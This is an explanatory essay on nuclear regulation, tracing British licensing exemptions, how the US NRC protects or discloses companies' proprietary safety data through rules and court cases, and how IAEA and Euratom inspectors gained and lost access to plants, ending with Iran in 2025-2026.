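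The argument about expertise was fair in 1959, but it was less convincing for Windscale, where the fire had started during what Macmillan called routine maintenance on a reactor that had been running for years. Instead of requiring the Authority to hold a licence, the prime minister directed it to follow the licensing department's codes as far as practicable and to keep the department informed about safety. Ministers also exempted government departments, because they thought it improper for one department to license another. The United States had made a similar exception for its government plants.

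The 1965 Act still said that "no person other than the Authority" needed a licence in order to use a site for a reactor. The exemptions then ended in stages between the early 1970s and 1997:

| Date | What came under licensing |
|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Fuel production and reprocessing, when the Authority's production group became British Nuclear Fuels |
| 1987 | Refuelling of nuclear submarines at the naval dockyards, when the government hired contractors to run them |
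| 1990s | The Authority's remaining sites |
| 1997 | The atomic weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield |

The first two changes happened when the state gave the work to a company or a contractor. That fits the Act's original logic of licensing businesses and leaving the state to supervise itself. By 2014 the opening words of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* had become "No person may use a site," with no mention of the Authority.

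### From the Ministry of Power to the Office for Nuclear Regulation

For its first fifteen years, the inspectorate belonged to departments that also had an interest in nuclear power. It began in the Ministry of Power, which was responsible for the electricity industry, then moved through the Ministry of Technology, the Department of Trade and Industry, and the Department of Energy. In 1975 it moved to the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety. History of Occupational Safety and Health describes this transfer as reluctant. After the transfer, the inspectorate decided what was safe enough without answering to any department responsible for the nuclear programme.

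The government created the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011 as an agency within the Health and Safety Executive, and made it a separate public corporation in 2014. ONR also regulates security and checks safeguards on nuclear material. Before it issues a licence, it assesses whether the site is suitable and whether the applicant has a capable organisation and enough resources, according to the IET's *Legal framework of nuclear power*. The licence lasts for the whole life of the plant, but the regulator loses some leverage during decommissioning, because an operator that has shut its reactor for good doesn't need permission to restart it.

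In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded that British nuclear regulation had become too slow, costly and complicated. It proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to make final decisions on projects that need approval from ONR and several other bodies.

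## How could regulators see company secrets without giving them away?

Once regulators could demand almost any technical document about a reactor, the companies that designed reactors had to hand over test results and calculations that their competitors would have liked to read. The law then had to specify whether the regulator could see the information, what it could use the information for, and whether the public could see it too. Anything released to the public would also be available to competitors. Britain made it a crime to disclose information without the minister's permission. The American rules are more complicated because the public may read the regulator's files by default.

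### When the government had the secrets

In 1954 most American companies had few reactor secrets to protect. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had most of the country's reactors, and much of what it knew was Restricted Data, so a manufacturer could not design much without access to the AEC's files. In the 1954 Act, Congress allowed companies this access. It kept the security checks on employees that it had required since 1946, but moved most of them from the Federal Bureau of Investigation to the Civil Service Commission. Congress also told the AEC to keep reviewing its secrets and to declassify whatever it could publish without undue risk.

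Companies that worked closely with the AEC risked losing their patents. Under section 152, an atomic invention made under a contract or "other relationship" with the AEC counted as the AEC's own, even if the AEC had paid nothing towards it, though the AEC could waive its claim. Anyone who applied for an atomic patent had to state under oath how the invention came about, and the AEC then had 90 days to claim the patent. The inventor could contest the claim before a patent board and then in court. Under section 155, inventors could not patent an idea that someone in the secret government programme had already had, even though they had no way to find out about it.

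In other ways Congress relaxed the patent rules of 1946. It now barred patents only on inventions useful solely in weapons, and it gave inventors a year to revive applications that the patent office had refused under the old law. Inventors also had 90 days to report inventions, instead of 60. But Section 151 widened the duty to report to cover anything useful in producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy, including civilian reactors as well as bombs.

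Section 153 let the AEC force a patent owner to share an invention. A company that had an AEC licence, or had applied for one, could ask the AEC to let it use somebody else's atomic patent. The AEC had to hold a hearing within 60 days. It could grant the request if the invention was of primary importance both to atomic energy and to the company's work, the work was of primary importance to the Act's purposes, and the owner would not offer reasonable terms. The owner received a royalty but could not get a court order to stop the other company from using the invention. The section originally covered only patents with applications filed before September 1959. This cut-off suggests that Congress saw compulsory licensing mainly as a way to help newcomers catch up with the few firms that had already worked for the AEC.

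### What Congress promised the companies

Patents are public documents, so section 153 did not expose any secrets. Companies worried more about unpatented know-how, such as manufacturing methods or test results. The Third Circuit's ruling in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1977) traces how Congress abandoned its 1946 policy of using licensees' technical data to help other companies enter the business. The first bills in 1954 would have let the AEC demand only the data it needed for defence and for public health and safety. Industry representatives told Congress that this was an improvement but did not go far enough.

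Congress then added a sentence to section 103 saying that the AEC could use the information only for those purposes. Sterling Cole, the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, explained that the AEC must not pass the information to outsiders, because the company that developed an idea had a commercial right to it. The companies also wanted compensation if the AEC's use of their information hurt them competitively. Congress did not agree, but it did promise compensation when the AEC gave another country Restricted Data that came from a private patent application.

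Congress had therefore decided that the AEC could see whatever information it found necessary and use it for defence and safety. Congress was less clear about whether the public could see it too. Cole's explanation suggested that it should stay secret, but publishing a safety analysis can also protect safety, since an outsider may find a mistake in it.

The AEC's rule, issued in February 1956, opened its official records to the public by default. The AEC could withhold a document if the public interest did not require disclosure and disclosure would harm somebody. In 1973 it reconsidered the rule and listed five options, including keeping trade secrets out of licence applications altogether and protecting them for only a limited time. The NRC, which had since replaced the AEC, rejected both in 1976. It continued to weigh each claim of confidentiality against the public interest and gave companies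 a fuller list of criteria to meet.

### How a company keeps a page secret

The rule is now section 2.390 (formerly 2.790) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, a company must ask for secrecy when it submits the document. It marks each page that contains proprietary information and gives the reason next to the passage. The NRC has no duty to check unmarked pages for secrets and may publish those pages.

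The company must also send an affidavit, a sworn statement, from a senior manager authorised to review such claims. The manager must show where the information is, explain why it should stay secret, and describe the specific harm that publication would do. The owner of the information must sign the affidavit even if somebody else submits the document, as often happens when an electricity company sends the NRC its reactor manufacturer's analysis.

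NRC officials first decide whether the information is confidential. They consider whether the owner has kept it in confidence, whether companies customarily keep such information confidential and have a rational reason to, whether the company sent it to the NRC in confidence, and whether it is available in public sources. If they decide it is confidential, they weigh the company's concern about competition against the public's right to know the basis and likely effects of the NRC's decision. They can therefore publish a document even if it contains a genuine trade secret.

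Companies are supposed to put their secret information in a separate document as far as possible. For environmental reviews, NRC's *Proprietary information* also calls for a summary that the public can read.

The NRC's staff read the full document in every case. In international inspections, by contrast, managed access lets the host shield sensitive items from the inspectors. The NRC can also show the document to contractors and other government officials under a protective agreement, and to the parties in a licensing hearing under a protective order. The hearing can go into closed session when it reaches the secret parts. A group that opposes a reactor may therefore be able to read the manufacturer's calculations, but it is not allowed to give them to a newspaper.

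Under the 1976 rule, a company that lost its claim to confidentiality could usually ask for the document back before the NRC published it. The NRC would then ignore the document when making its decision, so the company might protect its secret but hurt its application. The current rule makes documents harder to withdraw. For example, a company cannot take back one that forms part of the basis for a licensing decision or one that somebody has already requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Keeping a document is different from publishing it, a point that came up when the NRC revised the rule, according to the Federal Register (2003). Commenters on the revision said that the existing system worked fairly well and that they did not want more elaborate marking requirements.

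The rule also classes some material as commercial information even though it has little to do with business, such as letters about a plant's guards and its methods for tracking nuclear material. The NRC has good security reasons to keep this material from the public.

### Westinghouse's report on a broken pipe

Reactor manufacturers file some reports in two versions, a complete one for the NRC's staff and one for the public with the secret parts removed. In June 1980, for example, the manufacturer Westinghouse sent the NRC a study done for the owners of its reactors. It examined how the sudden break of a large coolant pipe near the reactor vessel can push the vessel sideways and strain its supports. Westinghouse's covering letter, *Application for Withholding Proprietary Information from Public Disclosure* (1980), lists two reports under a single title, numbered 9748 and 9749.

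Westinghouse relied on its affidavits from June 1977 and December 1978 for this study instead of writing a new one. It told the NRC that the material was of the same technical type as earlier submissions and that the old affidavits applied equally well. Another Westinghouse affidavit shows that Wiesemann, the manager of licensing programmes in the division that made the reactors, usually signed them. In it, he swore that the company had specifically delegated the review of proprietary information to him.

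Reusing an affidavit saves work on both sides, but it weakens the check. A statement sworn in 1977 can explain why Westinghouse keeps a certain kind of calculation secret but can hardly explain what harm would come from publishing a particular result three years later.

Suppose the secret part of the study was Westinghouse's method for calculating the force on the vessel, which the company had tested at great expense. The claim to secrecy would look strong, because a competitor could use the method to avoid paying for its own tests. Someone living near a reactor would mainly want to know how large a break Westinghouse had assumed, whether the supports would hold, and by what margin. Westinghouse could have published all of that without revealing the method, and the NRC would probably have been satisfied.

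The harder case is a neighbour who suspects the method is wrong. The public version would not help her much, because the results it gives depend on that method. She would have to join a hearing, get access under a protective order and find an expert who could check the calculations. Otherwise she would have to trust that the NRC's staff had checked them properly.

Some confidentiality claims cover very little of a document. In August 1980, a letter from the NRC (1980) listed only eight pages as proprietary in a Westinghouse application to amend a nuclear materials licence.

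### Westinghouse goes to court

Westinghouse had challenged the 1976 rule as soon as the NRC issued it. The company argued that Congress had promised in 1954 to keep licensees' secrets from everyone outside the agency. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that Congress had wanted to discourage disclosure but rejected the rest of the argument. Congress had let the NRC use the information to protect health and safety, and the judges reasoned that publication could serve that purpose by helping the public take part in hearings and courts review the NRC's decisions. A company that applied for a licence accepted possible publication as a condition. The NRC still could not publish the information for unrelated purposes, and a company that expected it to do so could go to court before publication.

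Companies got less protection when the NRC wrote general rules. If the NRC based a final rule on information that a company had volunteered, the information became public. Westinghouse complained that it had to choose between giving up its secrets and keeping quiet while the NRC wrote a worse rule. The court answered that companies' right to be heard did not include a right to be heard in secret. A company could refuse to volunteer its information, and the NRC would then have to ask a court to enforce a subpoena.

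Westinghouse also argued that the government was taking its property without paying for it. The court called this fanciful in most cases, because a company that submits information to get a licence does so voluntarily and hopes to profit from it. The submission is voluntary only in a sense, since nobody can stay in the business of building reactors without dealing with the NRC. The court judged the rule only as written, and noted that Westinghouse had not accused the NRC of publishing licensing secrets for improper reasons under earlier versions of the rule. The case therefore gives little idea of how often companies actually lost secrets.

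Refusing to hand over a document until it was subpoenaed did not guarantee secrecy either. ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. NRC* (1984), a summary from a legal reporting service, describes an internal General Electric report that the NRC obtained under subpoena during a licensing hearing and later decided to release. A federal appeals court found that the NRC had apparently not broken the Freedom of Information Act or its own rules. But the text of the ruling on Justia shows that the judges struggled to work out the NRC's reasons, because its orders did not explain them.

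### The industry's private safety reports

The best-known dispute was over reports from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that the operators set up after Three Mile Island. The institute's reports to the NRC covered the construction and operation of nuclear plants and were based on candid comments from plant employees. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC to release some of the reports.

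The group made its request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. The NRC relied on the fourth of the Act's nine exemptions, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 1974 a court had ruled that commercial information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

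The institute had no obvious competitors, so the case depended mostly on the first part of the test. According to the Justice Department's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), a district court ruled for the NRC in 1986, but an appeals panel sent the case back the following year for evidence of how disclosure would affect the quality of the reports. The district court ruled for the NRC again in 1990, this time mainly because disclosure would make the agency less efficient and effective. Part of the argument, according to the department's *Significant New Decisions* (1991), was that disclosure would create antagonism. A second appeals panel found this evidence insufficient too, but two of its three judges suggested that the full court should reconsider the test.

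In August 1992 the full court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the old test for information that companies have to give the government. But when a company volunteers information that it would not customarily release to the public, the agency can withhold it without proof of harm. The majority reasoned that the government's main concern with volunteered information is to keep receiving it, while its main concern with compulsory information is its reliability. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993.

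The NRC had the power to demand this kind of information from the industry, but had not used it here. A company's information could therefore get stronger protection if the company handed it over voluntarily than if the NRC ordered it to. This gives companies a reason to be open with the regulator, but it also lets the regulator and the industry keep embarrassing information from the public by keeping reporting voluntary when the NRC could require it.

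The distinction makes some sense in the institute's case, since employees might have become less candid if the NRC had subpoenaed the reports. But neither appeals panel had accepted that the NRC and the institute had proved this. The full court protected the reports under a new test that did not require such proof.

### A case about grocery shops

In 2019 the Supreme Court also changed the test for whether information that companies must give the government is confidential. A newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the government how much each grocery shop received in food benefits. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), commercial information is confidential "at least" where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not require proof of substantial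 competitive harm, because the Freedom of Information Act does not mention it. Six justices supported the opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption*.

After this ruling, a nuclear company required to submit a report is in nearly as strong a position as one that volunteers it. The words "at least" leave some doubt about what happens if the agency gave no assurance of privacy.

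The NRC changed its own rule in November 2025, as part of a wider revision of its regulations that President Trump had ordered that May. Until then, its staff had also considered how much publication would harm the owner's competitive position. They took into account the information's value, what it had cost to develop, and how easily others could acquire or duplicate it, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). The NRC dropped this factor without asking for public comment because it considered the change procedural. It said in the Federal Register's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) that companies would save a little work and that it had found no disadvantages.

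The change may matter less than it seems, because companies' affidavits must still describe the specific harm that publication would do, and NRC officials must still weigh the company's "demonstrated concern" about competition against the public's right to know. But a company with little evidence of harm can now more easily establish that its information is confidential, and the NRC can then publish it only if it finds that the public interest is strong enough to override the claim.

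### Officials who leak

Under the U.S. *Trade Secrets Act*, a federal official who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority commits a crime punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose the job. British law in 1965 allowed up to two years in prison for disclosing information from a nuclear inspection. U.S. officials who publish a document under the NRC's rule don't violate the Act, because the Third Circuit held in the Westinghouse case that the rule gives them the necessary authority.

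Punishing an official for disclosing a secret does not make it secret again, so companies benefit more from being able to stop a release in advance. Under the 1976 rule, the NRC had to wait at least 30 days after rejecting a company's confidentiality claim before publishing the document, which gave the company time to go to court. The current rule requires the NRC to wait only "a reasonable time."

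### The case against secrecy, and the reply

Critics of these rules argue that outsiders cannot check a safety decision if they cannot see the evidence for it. The NRC's staff might repeat a manufacturer's mistake, especially if they rely on its calculations, and an independent engineer might catch it. The Third Circuit accepted much of this argument in 1977, when it held that publication could help protect the public. Critics can also point out that the current test rewards habitual secrecy, because a company that never publishes its safety reports can truthfully swear that it customarily keeps them private.

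The usual argument for secrecy is that companies will tell the regulator less if it publishes what they say. This is less convincing for safety calculations, which a manufacturer has to submit to get a reactor approved, so the NRC would probably receive them even if it published every page. A better reason to protect them is that companies would spend less on tests if their competitors could get the results for free. The usual argument is stronger for the institute's reports, since an employee who expects his complaint to appear in a newspaper may not make it. The evidence for this is mostly common sense and the industry's own word, but it would be hard to test without publishing the reports and seeing whether employees stopped talking.

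Protective orders are a reasonable compromise for people who take part in a licensing hearing and can afford an expert. They don't help someone who lives near a plant licensed decades ago, because there is no longer a hearing to join.

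## How did international inspectors gain entry to other countries' plants?

A company that turns away a national inspector can lose its licence, and a court can order it to let the inspector in. International inspectors have much weaker backing because the government of the country they visit issues the licences and commands the police. In practice, they can enter a plant only if that government has agreed to let them in and still agrees on the day. Diplomats have spent eighty years trying to make such agreements broader and harder to withdraw.

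### Three hundred inspectors for one plant

In January 1946 a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who later became the AEC's first chairman, led the group. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a New Jersey telephone company. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

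In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea most people had at the time, that nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Civilian and military programmes do much of the same work, so inspectors would spend most of their time watching lawful activity and guessing what the owners meant to do with it. Each nation would also suspect its rivals of preparing to cheat, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

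Inspection on this scale would also be unpleasant for both the inspectors and the people they inspected. The report cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing gas through membranes, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would be foreigners with legal immunities and access to industrial secrets, which the consultants thought Americans would resent as much as anyone. Good people would not want the job, because the motive it offered was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task."

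The consultants also doubted that a body that only inspected could keep up with the science. Inspectors who had never heard of the principle behind a factory would not know what to look for.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made dangerous amounts of fissionable material, and do its own research. Nations and companies could do safer work under licence. This would make inspection easier, because inspectors who found anyone else running an enrichment plant would not have to establish its purpose. The plan was conceivable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron.

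Owning the plants would not have let the Authority stop a determined government, since a state that could expel an inspector could also seize a plant. The consultants wanted a violation to be obvious early enough for other countries to react. Their plan asked governments to give up a great deal of control, mainly for early warning rather than prevention.

### Baruch's penalties

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority but weakened its claim to ownership. The authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and its control over mines would depend on local conditions.

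Baruch's main addition was a demand for swift and certain punishment of violations. He insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working.

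Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, described Gromyko's plan in a cable as a ban on making and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. Each government's position was reasonable from its own standpoint. The Americans would not give up their bombs before they could inspect the Soviet Union, and the Soviets did not want to open their country while only the Americans had bombs.

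The UN commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the plan also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* attributes the plan's failure to that veto. The Department of Energy describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. Baruch's attack on the veto gave the Soviets an easy reason to object, but the plan would probably have failed even if he had accepted the veto, because Stalin was already rushing to build a bomb and was unlikely to let foreign managers run Soviet plants.

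### Two inspectorates in 1957

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, and international ownership was no longer a serious prospect. That December President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect nuclear material from the countries that had it and supply it to others for peaceful use. Countries that wanted uranium, equipment or training would accept inspectors in return.

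The IAEA came into being on this basis in July 1957. In March of that year, six west European countries had signed the treaty that created Euratom, a community meant to build up a shared nuclear industry. Its executive, the Commission, got its own inspectors. Although Euratom and the IAEA differed in almost everything else, Article 81 of the Euratom treaty and Article XII of the IAEA's statute define inspectors' access in nearly the same words. Both give inspectors access "at all times" to all places and data, and to anyone whose job involves the materials or equipment under safeguards, as far as they need it for their task.

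| | Euratom | IAEA under its 1957 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts inspection | Every member, by joining | Only states that take the agency's help or ask it to inspect |
| What inspectors look for | Any use other than the one the owner declared | Any military use |
| If a state blocks an inspector | The Commission asks the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and gets a decision within three days | The agency's board can stop its help, ask for its materials back, and report the state to the United Nations |

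Euratom's powers were closer to those of a national regulator. If delay was dangerous, the Commission could order an inspection itself and get the court's approval afterwards. The member state then had to make sure the inspectors got in. The Commission could also punish a company directly, by taking back nuclear material or putting the plant under an outside administrator for up to four months. However, the treaty did not forbid bombs. It exempted material that a member was processing for defence, which suited France. Inspectors checked only that civilian material stayed in civilian use.

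The IAEA had to cover countries that shared no court and often did not trust each other. Article XII of its statute gave it powers only over its own projects and over arrangements where the parties had asked for safeguards. A state that joined the agency but requested neither did not have to admit inspectors. While diplomats were negotiating the statute, India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, complained that inspections would fall on countries that needed help, while those that could manage alone would escape them. He was right, and in the early years even countries that needed help could often avoid the agency. The United States sold reactors and fuel under its own agreements and sent its own inspectors, so the IAEA had little to inspect.

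### From single reactors to whole countries

Japan made the first request in 1959, asking the IAEA for three tonnes of uranium for a research reactor. The agency's first general safeguards rules, written in 1961, covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, too small for a normal commercial power station. The United States let the agency's inspectors practise on four of its small reactors.

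A broader system followed in 1965. In 1966 the agency extended it to plants that reprocess used fuel, and in 1968 to plants that make fuel (NPT Briefing Book, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). The number of routine visits depended on how much material a plant held or handled. A plant with no more than a kilogram of plutonium might get no routine visits, while inspectors could visit one with more than 60 kilograms at any time.

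These agreements still covered only particular items, such as an imported reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it made. The same country could build another reactor next door and keep inspectors out of it. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the IAEA did not inspect it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, whether imported or produced at home. About fifty governments then negotiated a model safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. Iran's agreement, which took effect in May 1974, is of this type (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*, 1974).

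The new agreements covered far more material but gave inspectors narrower routine access. West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries worried that foreign inspectors would pass secrets to competitors, especially as the nuclear powers did not have to accept inspection themselves. In response, the United States and Britain promised to open some of their civilian plants to inspection. Researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany argued that inspectors could track the material by measuring it at a few well-chosen places, without seeing the whole plant.

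The model agreement adopted this idea. On a routine visit, inspectors can read a plant's accounting records but can go only to the **strategic points** that the agency and the state have agreed for that plant. In a fuel factory, these might be the door where uranium arrives, the scales where workers weigh it, and the store for finished fuel. An inspector can check the weights without seeing the machine that presses the fuel into shape.

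Other provisions also protect secrets. The agency may ask only for the information it needs. A state can insist that inspectors read particularly sensitive design documents on its premises, so that the agency never holds a copy. The state can also object to individual inspectors.

Inspectors normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours if a plant holds plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and they can make some routine inspections without warning. If the agency thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a **special inspection**, which may go beyond the strategic points and beyond declared plants. The state has to agree to the extra access, but the agency's board can call on the state to act urgently.

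### Eight kilograms in a month

The model agreement aims at the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it does not define a significant quantity. The IAEA later settled on 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These are roughly the amounts from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for some waste. The agency's time limits for detection depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month, and of plutonium still in used fuel within three months.

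Suppose a store holds 400 kilograms of separated plutonium in 200 cans of 2 kilograms each. Four cans make a significant quantity. Inspectors come every month, count the cans and compare their numbers with the owner's ledger. If four cans are missing, the count will show it. But the owner might have emptied four cans and refilled them with something of the same weight, so the inspectors must also measure what is inside.

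If they choose *n* cans at random, the chance that they miss all four fakes is about (1 − *n*/200)⁴. Measuring ten cans would give them only about a 19% chance of finding a fake. For a 90% chance, they need to measure about 88, nearly half the store. Tamper-evident seals and cameras reduce the work, because the inspectors don't have to remeasure a can every month if its seal is intact and the recording shows nobody touched it.

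Some weapons specialists think 8 kilograms is too high a threshold, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6. A lower one would take inspectors more time. If a significant quantity were 4 kilograms, they would be looking for two fake cans instead of four, and would have to measure about 137 cans to have the same 90% chance of finding at least one.

Plutonium is harder to account for when it is moving through pipes. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kilograms a year. If its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the annual accounts could be out by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if no one has stolen anything. So inspectors at such plants have to watch the process and balance the accounts much more often than once a year. Even perfect accounts cover only the material that inspectors know about.

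### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was an NPT member with a safeguards agreement, and the IAEA had regularly inspected its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the agency the right to look anywhere in the country. IAEA inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

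The Iraqis were trying several ways to separate the two kinds of uranium, including calutrons, large machines that use magnets. In June 1991 inspectors tried to enter a military site near Fallujah, and soldiers fired over their heads while trucks carried equipment out the back. The inspectors photographed the calutrons on the trucks.

Lilienthal's group had warned that inspectors would miss a factory whose principle they had never heard of, but the principle Iraq used was well known. The Manhattan Project had used calutrons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the group had visited, and the United States had later published much of the design. Most experts had dismissed the method as obsolete, and nobody was looking for it. The IAEA arguably had enough legal authority, since Iraq had agreed to put all its nuclear material under safeguards and the agency could have asked for a special inspection.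 But it lacked the information to know where to ask, and it habitually checked only what states had declared.

North Korea soon tested whether a special inspection would work when the agency knew where to look. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. But the inspectors' samples appeared to come from several different years. Chemists can estimate when plutonium was separated because one form of it slowly decays into another element, americium. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like disguised stores for the separation waste.

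The IAEA asked to visit the two sites, and when North Korea refused, the agency formally requested a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea said the sites were military and off limits. In March it announced it would leave the NPT. In April the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to cooperate but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, just before the withdrawal took effect. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

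The agency had done much better in North Korea than in Iraq. It had found the discrepancy within months, using its own measurements and a member state's intelligence, and had used its strongest legal power. But its inspectors still could not get in, and it depended on governments that could not agree on what to do next.

### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the IAEA made some reforms under its existing authority. In 1992, for instance, its board asked states to send the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, they could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant was nearly finished. The rest needed states' consent, and in May 1997 the board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement with the agency.

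States that accept the protocol must give much more information about their nuclear activities. They declare uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle even if it uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and factories that make certain specialised equipment, such as the spinning tubes for centrifuges (the machines most countries now use to enrich uranium). They also report exports of such equipment. Inspectors can compare these declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite photographs. If a country makes more centrifuge parts than its declared plants could use, inspectors have a reason to ask where the rest went.

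The protocol also lets inspectors go to more places, under what it calls **complementary access**. They can visit any place on a nuclear site, as well as the mines, factories and laboratories that the state has declared. They must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours (less in exceptional cases) for a building on a site where they are already inspecting. Two hours is probably too short to dismantle and clean an enrichment hall, though it might be enough to move a few documents. Inspectors must choose places selectively rather than work through all the buildings in order. If they are following up a question or an inconsistency, they must usually give the state a chance to explain it first.

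**Environmental sampling** makes short visits more useful. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a wall or machine, and a laboratory checks it for uranium particles too small to see. Each particle has the same enrichment level as the material it came from. Enrichment plants leak these particles however carefully people clean them, so a sample from one dusty corner can show that a plant has enriched uranium to 60% when its owner has declared 5%. Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to take samples at any location in the country. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency another way, such as by offering a nearby location.

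The protocol lets countries protect military and company secrets through **managed access**, an idea negotiators had developed for chemical-weapons inspection. The host can ask to shield information that would help others build weapons, details of the plant's security, or commercial secrets. But the arrangements must not stop inspectors from getting credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

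The manager of a factory that makes centrifuge tubes by a commercially secret process might cover the control panels, switch off the computer screens and lead inspectors along a fixed route. The inspectors need to know whether anyone has brought in uranium, not how the machines are set, so they wipe surfaces, carry a radiation detector and count the finished tubes. If a locked room lies off the route, they might agree to look in from the doorway or take a sample just inside. If the manager refuses every such option, the agency can report that it could not determine whether uranium had been brought in, and the state would then have to resolve the question.

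The protocol's main weakness is that a state can decline it and remain a full member of the NPT. More than 140 states now have the protocol in force, but a government planning a secret programme has the most reason to refuse it.

### Iran and the loss of access

Iran's case shows how a state can withdraw access in stages. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006, and again from 2016, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In February 2021 it stopped again, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. Iran also stopped sending early designs for new plants, though the IAEA says it had no right to stop. The agency had therefore lost track of Iran's centrifuge numbers more than four years before anyone bombed an Iranian enrichment plant.

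Routine inspections under the 1974 agreement continued, so the agency still knew a good deal about Iran's uranium. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of that agreement, after years of unanswered questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

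IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency in July 2025. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran ended that agreement in November, on the day the agency's board passed another resolution against it. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks. The United States and Israel attacked again later that month.

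The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* also reports that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but it has now gone about seventeen months without checking this stock.

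Inspectors call this a loss of **continuity of knowledge**. While they could visit, they based each month's accounts on the last, using seals and camera recordings to show that nothing had moved in between. After a gap in those records, they cannot resume from the old figures. If they get back into the bombed sites, they will have to find and measure the uranium, then decide whether a shortfall means that somebody took it or that the bombs buried or scattered it.

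Iran argues that the attacks changed the situation, and the IAEA accepts that they were unprecedented. Iranian officials also fear that the United States could use inspectors' findings to choose new targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an account from the Iranian news agency ABNA. This fear has some precedent, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's leaders.

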